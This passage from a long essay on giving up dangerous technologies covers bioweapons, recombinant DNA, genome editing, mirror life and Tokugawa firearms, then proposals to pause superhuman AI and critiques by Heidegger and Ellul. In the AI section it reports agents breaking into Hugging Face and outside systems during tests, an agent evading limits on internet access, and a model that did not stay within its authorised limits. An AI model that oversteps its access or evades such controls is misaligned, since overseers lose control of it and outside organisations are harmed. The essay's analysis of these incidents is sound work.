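Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment is the American decision to abandon biological weapons. President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. Joy says the United States gave up the weapons because they would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The United States also had little to lose, because it had nuclear weapons and its commanders doubted the value of weapons that depend on the wind and take days to work.

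The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Joy doesn't mention this in his passage on the convention, although Russia had admitted to the programme eight years before he wrote.

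Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was hard to detect because the convention has no inspectors and the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

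Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The American restraint was genuine, but it did not reassure the Soviets, who had no way to check it. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might expose companies' secrets. Joy had foreseen this obstacle.

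The example therefore supports a narrower claim than Joy's. A country can give up a class of weapons on its own and keep to that decision for more than half a century, as the United States appears to have done. But a treaty without verification did not stop a state that wanted the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also cites, does provide for inspectors. They confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, but Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining.

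### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins, new antibiotic resistance, or genes from animal viruses. Berg had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, after another scientist objected.

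The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted only seven months, and no breach of it has come to light. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions to match the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would have to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

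Asilomar is a better example of a pause than of relinquishment. The scientists stopped to work out how to continue safely, and they lost little by waiting a few months. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, hardly any companies depended on it, and many of the laboratories' leaders knew one another. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting did not test whether scientists could agree about deliberate misuse.

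### Heritable genome editing

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety of editing was clearer and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

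This breach required only a small team and help from people working in fertility treatment. Several American scientists knew about He's plans or the pregnancy, and some told him they disapproved, but none alerted the public. Joy's proposed oath depends on scientists reporting violations, so their silence counts against it.

The restraint held, however. China made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and no other scientist has credibly announced the birth of an edited child. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

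Heritable editing may be harder to give up if it becomes safe. Many scientists oppose it mainly because it can cause unintended genetic changes, and this objection will weaken as the methods improve. In 2025 the company Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe enough to use.

### What mirror life would be

Mirror life is the closest current case to the relinquishment Joy wanted, because it could copy itself and scientists are trying to give it up before anyone can build it.

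Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds DNA and RNA from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

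The case against mirror life does not extend to single mirror molecules, some of which are already useful. The body's enzymes don't easily break them down, so drugs made from them can last longer. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, a treatment for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids.

Until recently, many synthetic biologists also wanted to make a whole mirror cell. In 2018, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for 80 or 90 synthetic-cell researchers. One attendee recalls in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that nobody in the room thought mirror cells were a bad idea. The next year, the foundation awarded nearly $4 million to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale for work intended "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic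 mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

### Why its would-be makers changed their minds

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for work towards creating mirror bacteria to stop. Most of them had at first doubted that these bacteria could pose a major risk. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) summarised a 299-page technical report.

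Their main concern is that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. To produce many kinds of antibody, for example, the body cuts up a foreign protein and displays the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably lead to antibodies. Ordinary bacteria constantly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. They would not have to be adapted to a particular species, so they might infect a wide range of animals and plants.

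Mirror bacteria might also be hard to get rid of outside the body. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, many predators might be unable to digest them, and most antibiotics from rival microbes might not affect them. They would be able to use fewer nutrients, but Adamala and colleagues thought the lack of enemies might more than make up for this. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including people.

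Engineers could make the bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, as the Foresight Institute's guidelines suggest for nanomachines. Adamala and colleagues reply that evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and that someone could deliberately remove it. New drugs might protect some people and crops, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

The danger of mirror bacteria is inferred from known biology and from experiments on separate molecules. It can't be confirmed without making the organism, which would create that danger. Restraint can be justified without certainty, though, because people would give up so little. The main practical use of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, and chemists have other ways to make those. More's objection that relinquishment would sacrifice cures is therefore weak here.

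Some of the 38 had to give up a goal of their own. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. Others had hoped to make one eventually. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, members of the group call themselves "passionate defenders" of free research and describe mirror bacteria as an exception. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group does not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Its members know the field, but no inspector has checked whether they are right.

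### What governments and advisers decided

Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and further meetings followed in Manchester and Singapore. According to The Debrief, the consensus after Paris was that self-regulation would not be enough. The US National Academies also held a workshop, but their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussions rather than agreed recommendations.

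International bodies were more definite. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) described catastrophic harm as plausible and the foreseeable benefits as few. In March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to agree on red lines. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

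The strongest rule so far comes from the United States government, which on 20 July 2026 classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, a category that federal agencies may not fund (United States Government, 2026). Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal money for up to five years. The ban does not cover private laboratories, and the government acknowledges that stopping them would take further legislation. But institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report every year any privately funded work of this kind, which makes some of it visible. Purely computational research remains legal unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern.

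No binding global ban on creating mirror life exists, and scientists disagree about where one should begin. Adamala and colleagues want to stop work before anyone produces a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of some ingredients. WHO reports that some scientists would stop earlier, at mirror ribosomes. An earlier limit would give up more of the useful research, but a later one might leave too little time to stop someone who is close to success.

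### Who disagrees

Hardly anyone now argues for making a mirror organism. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from a remark by John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and one of the 38 scientists who warned against mirror life. Glass says nearly everyone agrees. People still disagree about how likely the danger is, how soon it might arise and how much other research to restrict.

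The British government's chief scientific adviser chaired a more sceptical discussion in January 2025. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's notes of the discussion, reports that participants thought mirror organisms were at least decades away, if possible at all. They pointed out that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also keep it from causing some kinds of disease, and they thought some existing antibiotics could treat infections. They also thought that stopping all research into mirror life would leave Britain less able to manage the risks.

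The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The participants also wanted to prevent self-replicating mirror organisms, and two of the twelve, Greg Winter and Patrick Yizhi Cai, had signed the warning in *Science*. The participants accepted that even slight bacterial growth inside a body could be harmful, and that nobody could give antibiotics to an entire ecosystem. Their uncertainty about the disease is a reason to doubt the worst predictions, but it hardly justifies creating the organisms to test them.

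Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in a 2025 essay in *Nature* that mirror organisms remain a distant prospect and that restrictions aimed at them could hold back valuable work on mirror-image molecules. This is a serious objection to drawing a red line early, and it gets stronger the further away mirror organisms are.

Two of the 38, writing in Think Global Health, put that distance at 10 to 30 years. Since their warning, researchers at the University of Minnesota have assembled SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that can copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The scientists who described it in the Straits Times do not consider it alive, but they think there may be less time to set rules than people first believed.

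The proposals to restrict mirror life are closer to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment than to a ban on a whole field, because they would still allow most work on mirror molecules and synthetic cells. Restraint has held since December 2024, but it is untested because nobody could have built a mirror organism in that time.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

A much older example, Japan's retreat from guns, has been exaggerated in retelling. Portuguese traders introduced guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and bought fewer and fewer guns. Perrin, who was thinking of nuclear weapons, thought this showed that a country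 could choose to give up a military technology.

Later historians found a good deal of evidence against this account. David Howell showed in 2009 that guns were common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them against wild boar and deer. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and samurai continued to study gunnery. Demand for weapons of war fell mainly because the wars had ended. The government controlled guns and let military ones go out of date, but it did not give them up.

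Japan also had no foreign enemy able to exploit its weakness at the time. When American warships arrived in 1853, the country quickly began to rearm. At most, the example shows that a government can neglect a weapon for a long time while it faces no armed rival.

### A more systematic search

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has searched more methodically for "technological temptations", cases in which people had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back. Its researchers then asked what the technology would have been worth and why people held back. Jeffrey Heninger completed case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Rick Korzekwa summarised the lessons in 2023.

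They found that regulation, public opinion and the norms of experts and institutions had all held back valuable technologies, often without an outright ban. This corrects the belief that people always build whatever is profitable. Asking first whether a technology was valuable also excludes cases like unwanted weapons, which people lose nothing by giving up.

Three studies are too few to estimate how often restraint succeeds, and the method does not show whether restraint was wise. Challenge trials, for example, might have brought Covid vaccines into use sooner and saved many lives. The cases also differ from Joy's because France building more nuclear power stations did not affect the American decision to build fewer, whereas one country or laboratory that kept working on a self-replicating organism could undo everybody else's restraint.

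### What hand-picked cases can show

A single case can refute the claim that restraining a technology never works, or that it always does, but it can't show how often restraint works. Suppose people tried restraint 100 times and it lasted in 20 cases. A writer looking for encouragement might find ten of the successes and only the five most famous failures, so two-thirds of the list would be successes, when the actual rate was 20%. Someone looking for failures could produce a list just as misleading in the other direction.

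Comparing the cases is more informative than counting them.

| Case | Who stood to gain by continuing | Could others see cheating? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Both superpowers | Perhaps, with the agency in place | It never began |
| American biological weapons | Few people in the United States | Hardly | Since 1969, as far as anyone knows |
| Soviet biological weapons | The Soviet military | Not reliably | The Soviet Union never stopped |
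| Recombinant DNA | The scientists themselves | Probably, among so few laboratories | Seven months, then rules |
| Heritable genome editing | Ambitious scientists, clinics and some parents | Often only after a birth | Three years, then one known breach |
| Mirror life | Almost nobody | Partly | Since 2024, but untested |
| Tokugawa firearms | Few people during the long peace | Within Japan, to some extent | About two centuries, and only in part |

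Restraint lasted longest where people lost little by it. The United States still had other weapons when it gave up biological ones, and the shoguns had no war to fight when they restricted guns. Verification matters most when the temptation to cheat is strong, so the lack of it did no visible harm to the American decision but let the Soviet Union run a secret biological weapons program for years. Restraint was also easier when few people had the necessary skill, as in the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, though He Jiankui's editing of human embryos shows how quickly that advantage can disappear.

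These conditions tend to occur together, so seven cases are too few to tell which matters most. The cases do suggest that Joy chose a favourable example, because biological weapons offered the United States little that it did not already have, while genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could bring wealth and longer lives to almost everyone. The historical record better supports giving up narrow capabilities that few people want, such as mirror bacteria, than giving up the fields they come from.

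## Attempts to halt or slow superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is harder to give up than mirror bacteria, because companies expect to earn a great deal from it and several are close rivals. People have been trying to stop or slow its development since 2023, and in 2026 some of the leading developers joined them.

A complete proposal must specify what has to stop, what would end the halt, how to verify that everyone has stopped, and what happens to violators.

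### Five proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The signatories also wanted a lasting rule that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki.

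In October 2025 the institute published a shorter and stricter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports over 50,000 signatories. According to the blog reallyducksoup (2025), the institute's own polling found that 64 percent of people agreed and 5 percent supported the status quo.

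Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty the following month. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and research that brings superintelligence closer.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

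Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed that letter and went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

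| Proposal | What must stop | What would end the halt | How anyone would check | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months or more | Publicly, by unspecified means | Governments impose a moratorium if laboratories don't stop |
| October 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified | Not specified |
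| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | Development can go on without the risk of catastrophe | Chip registers and inspections | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not specified | With tools nobody has developed yet | Not specified |
| Amodei's September essay | Nothing, but progress slows | Evaluators confirm that safeguards are adequate | Evaluators work inside each company | Left to future laws |

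The October 2025 statement leaves the hardest questions open, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. Regulators could enforce a ban on superintelligence only if they knew in advance which training run would produce it. Compliance with MIRI's limit on computing power is easier to measure, but the limit would also stop many harmless projects.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to slow down now, but it is also compatible with a halt, since researchers could keep studying existing models. However,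 they could not test during a halt whether their safety methods still work on more capable ones.

### Counting chips

MIRI's treaty relies on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Most of these come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and check that each one goes to a registered data centre.

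The draft would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, without registering them. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach this limit. Anyone trying to break the limit much faster would need many more chips, either in one hidden place or in small groups linked over the internet.

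Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are being used for. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check the developer's account. Sampling from a register would not detect unregistered chips, but if a violator were using 1 percent of the registered ones, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the violator's chips about 95 percent of the time, regardless of the total number registered.

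Better algorithms would weaken the limit on training runs, just as they would weaken remote controls on large clusters, so the treaty also bans research on more efficient training. That ban would be much harder to verify, because people can do some of this research with ordinary computers or in conversation.

### A speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for American legislation, including a limit on how fast AI can contribute to its own improvement. A company would have to wait after training a new model before using it to develop better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's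 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The comparison fits because a fixed wait has little effect on slow development but a large effect on a runaway. Suppose the first model takes 128 days to build its successor and each later model takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Suppose also that all work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Wait per generation | Time for the first 8 generations | Time for the next 8 |
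|---|---|---|
| None | 255 days | 1 day |
| 14 days | 367 days | 113 days |
| 60 days | 735 days | 481 days |
| 90 days | 975 days | 721 days |

Without a waiting period, infinitely many generations would fit into 256 days. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. In practice the delay would be shorter than the table shows, because a company could keep working with its previous model during the wait. The rule also would not limit how much better each new model is than the last.

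In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Anthropic's version is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's wait would then add at most 12 weeks, while the wait Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

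On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards adequate at each level of capability, and that OpenAI suggested measuring capability by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from letting a model reason at length. OpenAI proposed no means of enforcement.

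### What the companies stopped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows the logic of the two-state game, in which a player that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Amodei says the leading American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart, so a promise with this condition would rarely apply.

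The pauses began that summer. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported OpenAI's first pause on 18 August. The table also draws on the companies' own statements and a Press Trust of India report from September.

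| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Outside security tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks for the training | Its own models' break-ins |
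| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Unclear on 1 December whether it had ended | An agent evaded limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Concern about misuse |

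OpenAI says its September pause put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Delaying a release is different from slowing research. When Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse but does little to prevent an intelligence explosion, because the company can still use the model to develop the next one.

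Outsiders cannot easily check the pauses either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew when it had originally planned to start training its next model, and only Anthropic will decide when it is ready. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, however, because Anthropic had mentioned it on 26 October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. It released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay had not yet interrupted its business.

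The companies acted separately. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, had proposed that a developer should stop when it finds a dangerous capability and tell its rivals, who would stop related work until adequate precautions were in place. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, but no agreement followed. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Competition law is one obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. Amodei says some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

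The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop valuable work for a few weeks after an embarrassing incident, and Anthropic's November delay suggests that a company will sometimes do so without one. No company has yet had to decide in public whether to keep waiting while a rival overtook it, so the pauses are poor evidence that one would. Anthropic's policy change in February suggests that it did not want to commit in advance to waiting in that situation. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the pauses slowed AI, because they do not know what the companies would otherwise have built or when.

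### Governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) describes its main commitments as internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may make companies more careful, but it does not require them to slow down. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

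Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The AI commentator Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories, wanting to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

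The United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a new dialogue in September, after Trump met President Xi. The channel might stop an accident from becoming a conflict, but neither measure limits what the two countries can build. A wider agreement looks difficult. Amodei wants China to help slow AI, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

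Some American politicians want binding laws. The state legislators who led the drafting of three AI safety laws wrote in a September letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone further with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The Democratic majority in the new Congress makes a law more likely, according to Punto Informatico, but Trump could veto it.

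### Those who doubt the danger

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and later founded several technology companies, thinks the public debate has become absurd. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called it "complete and absolute nonsense" that AI systems would come alive, resent being exploited and wipe out humanity. He wants governments to focus on near-term risks, such as those to computer security.

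This objection is a reasonable answer to some popular fears, but the case for slowing down does not depend on machines coming alive or feeling resentment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to be conscious to do something nobody had asked for.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They would rather make society better at withstanding failures than try to restrict access to powerful AI.

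Slow adoption should limit the harm AI can do in hospitals or courts. It offers less protection against a system that causes trouble from inside the company developing it, as OpenAI's agents did. But the damage was small, as Amodei himself says, so the case also fits the view that people can contain such failures and learn from them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the first few serious failures will be small enough to recover from.

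### Losing to China

Many opponents of a slowdown fear that China would take the lead. Amodei partly shares this concern and gives it as one reason he considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He estimates that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or American chip restrictions held it back.

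A column in The Jakarta Post argues that the United States should not race ahead even if China refuses to cooperate. It points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and that nuclear restraint came later. This is a fair reply to people who want permanent American dominance, but it is less helpful if the main danger is losing control of an AI system, because a second country with the technology could cause a disaster of its own.

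### Concentrating power

Other critics worry about who would enforce a slowdown. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that rules written for companies with large legal teams will protect those companies from new competitors. OpenAI makes a related claim that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

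This problem is more serious for some proposals than for others. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same wording would delay the leaders and give smaller companies a chance to catch up. Expensive audits could have the opposite effect. A treaty like MIRI's would give much more power to the officials who kept the chip register, because they would decide who could train large models anywhere in the world. Its supporters would have to get rival governments to trust those officials, a problem the Baruch Plan also faced.

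## Philosophical critiques of technology

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about giving up dangerous technologies, but both asked how people could have the benefits of technology without a disaster. Several philosophers have thought this question too narrow. Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul argued that technology does harm even when nothing goes wrong. Langdon Winner and Andrew Feenberg asked who decides its design.

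### Heidegger and the power station on the Rhine

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger accepts the common view that technology is a means to an end and a human activity, since this is as true of a jet aircraft as of a country sawmill. For the same reason, the view doesn't explain what is new about modern technology. He thinks it also makes control look like the only problem, and expects the wish for control to grow more urgent "the more technology threatens to slip from human control". Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's defences are both attempts at such control.

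Heidegger's own account starts with a silver chalice for a religious rite. Philosophers traditionally said that such an object has four causes: the silver, the object's shape, its purpose and the silversmith. Heidegger says the ancient Greeks thought the smith let the chalice appear by considering how the silver, the shape and the purpose belonged together, rather than by forcing a result on the metal. He calls this "bringing-forth" and gives a flower coming into bloom as another example. He concludes that all making is a kind of "revealing", or letting something show itself as what it is.

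In Martin Heidegger's view, modern technology reveals nature as a store of energy for people to extract, stockpile and distribute. An old windmill turned when the wind blew but stored no energy, whereas coal miners pile up coal so that it is ready when a factory needs steam. Peasants used to sow grain and watch over its growth, but farming has become "the mechanized food industry".

Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. A wooden bridge had joined the banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. He argues that the plant has changed what the river is, because people now see it as a supplier of water pressure. He contrasts this river with the one in Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine". He anticipates the objection that the Rhine is still part of the landscape, and answers that it is there only for the holiday industry to show to tour groups.

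Heidegger uses "standing-reserve" for anything that people treat only as available for further use, such as an airliner waiting on a runway. He calls the way of revealing that leads people to treat everything like this "enframing". People can become standing-reserve too, and he points to phrases such as "human resources" and the supply of patients for a clinic. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) illustrates what is lost with a forest, which people may stop seeing as sacred and value only for its wood.

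Heidegger's main fear is that enframing will drive out every other way of seeing things, until people no longer notice that there was any other way. He considers this a greater threat than deadly machines, and giving up a device would not remove it. If governments banned assemblers because the expected deaths outweighed the expected profits, they would still be treating the world as something to manage for the best return. Heidegger says that pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work come to the same thing. He hopes that art, which the Greeks also called *techne*, and reflection might keep other ways of seeing alive, but he admits that nobody can tell whether art will succeed.

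Heidegger's contrast between old and modern technology is too neat. Athens got its silver from the mines at Laurion, where thousands of slaves worked, so the silver in a Greek chalice may well have come from people and land that others treated as mere resources. Medieval millers also stored water in ponds to drive their wheels. His claim that modern people treat everything as a resource is hard to test, because he can explain away counterexamples, such as someone's love of the Rhine for its beauty, by calling them tourism.

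Heidegger's theory is also a poor guide to which technologies people should give up. In a 1949 lecture on which the essay is based, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, called mechanised farming "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. This comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that farming feeds people and gas chambers were built to murder them. Extinction would also end every way of seeing the Rhine, so deadly machines deserve more attention than he gives them. His narrower point still holds, because a calculation of deaths and profits can miss losses that nobody knows how to count.

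### Ellul and the most efficient method

Ellul, a French sociologist, published *The Technological Society*, his main book on the subject, in the same year as Heidegger's essay. He was more interested in what he called technique than in machines. An encyclopedia article on the book quotes his definition of technique, which covers all methods "rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. An assembly line is a technique in this sense, and so are propaganda, vocational guidance and the training of athletes.

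Ellul argues that technique grows by itself. Once one method is measurably more efficient than another, those who keep the old one fall behind, so people have little choice. Techniques from different fields also combine, and thousands of people make small improvements without a common plan. He concludes that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and tends to grow geometrically.

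Ellul's account of technology in *The Technological Society* (1964) is very close to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Both men describe a process that feeds on its own results and that no individual directs. Kurzweil doubts that ethical disputes can stop it, and Ellul says of the technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". Kurzweil expects the process to bring longer lives and greater minds, but Ellul thinks people escape natural necessities such as hunger only to become subject to artificial ones. His examples include the scientists who had to live in the desert at Los Alamos because their experiments were dangerous, and the would-be astronauts who put up with the discomfort of experimental camps.

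Ellul also thought that people lose sight of what their techniques are for. The aims had been clear a century and a half earlier, but by his time even comfort and rising living standards no longer seemed to be the goal. Some technicians proposed to calculate human needs scientifically and make meeting them the goal. He objected that this would leave out anything that could not be expressed mathematically, so people would have to change to suit the method.

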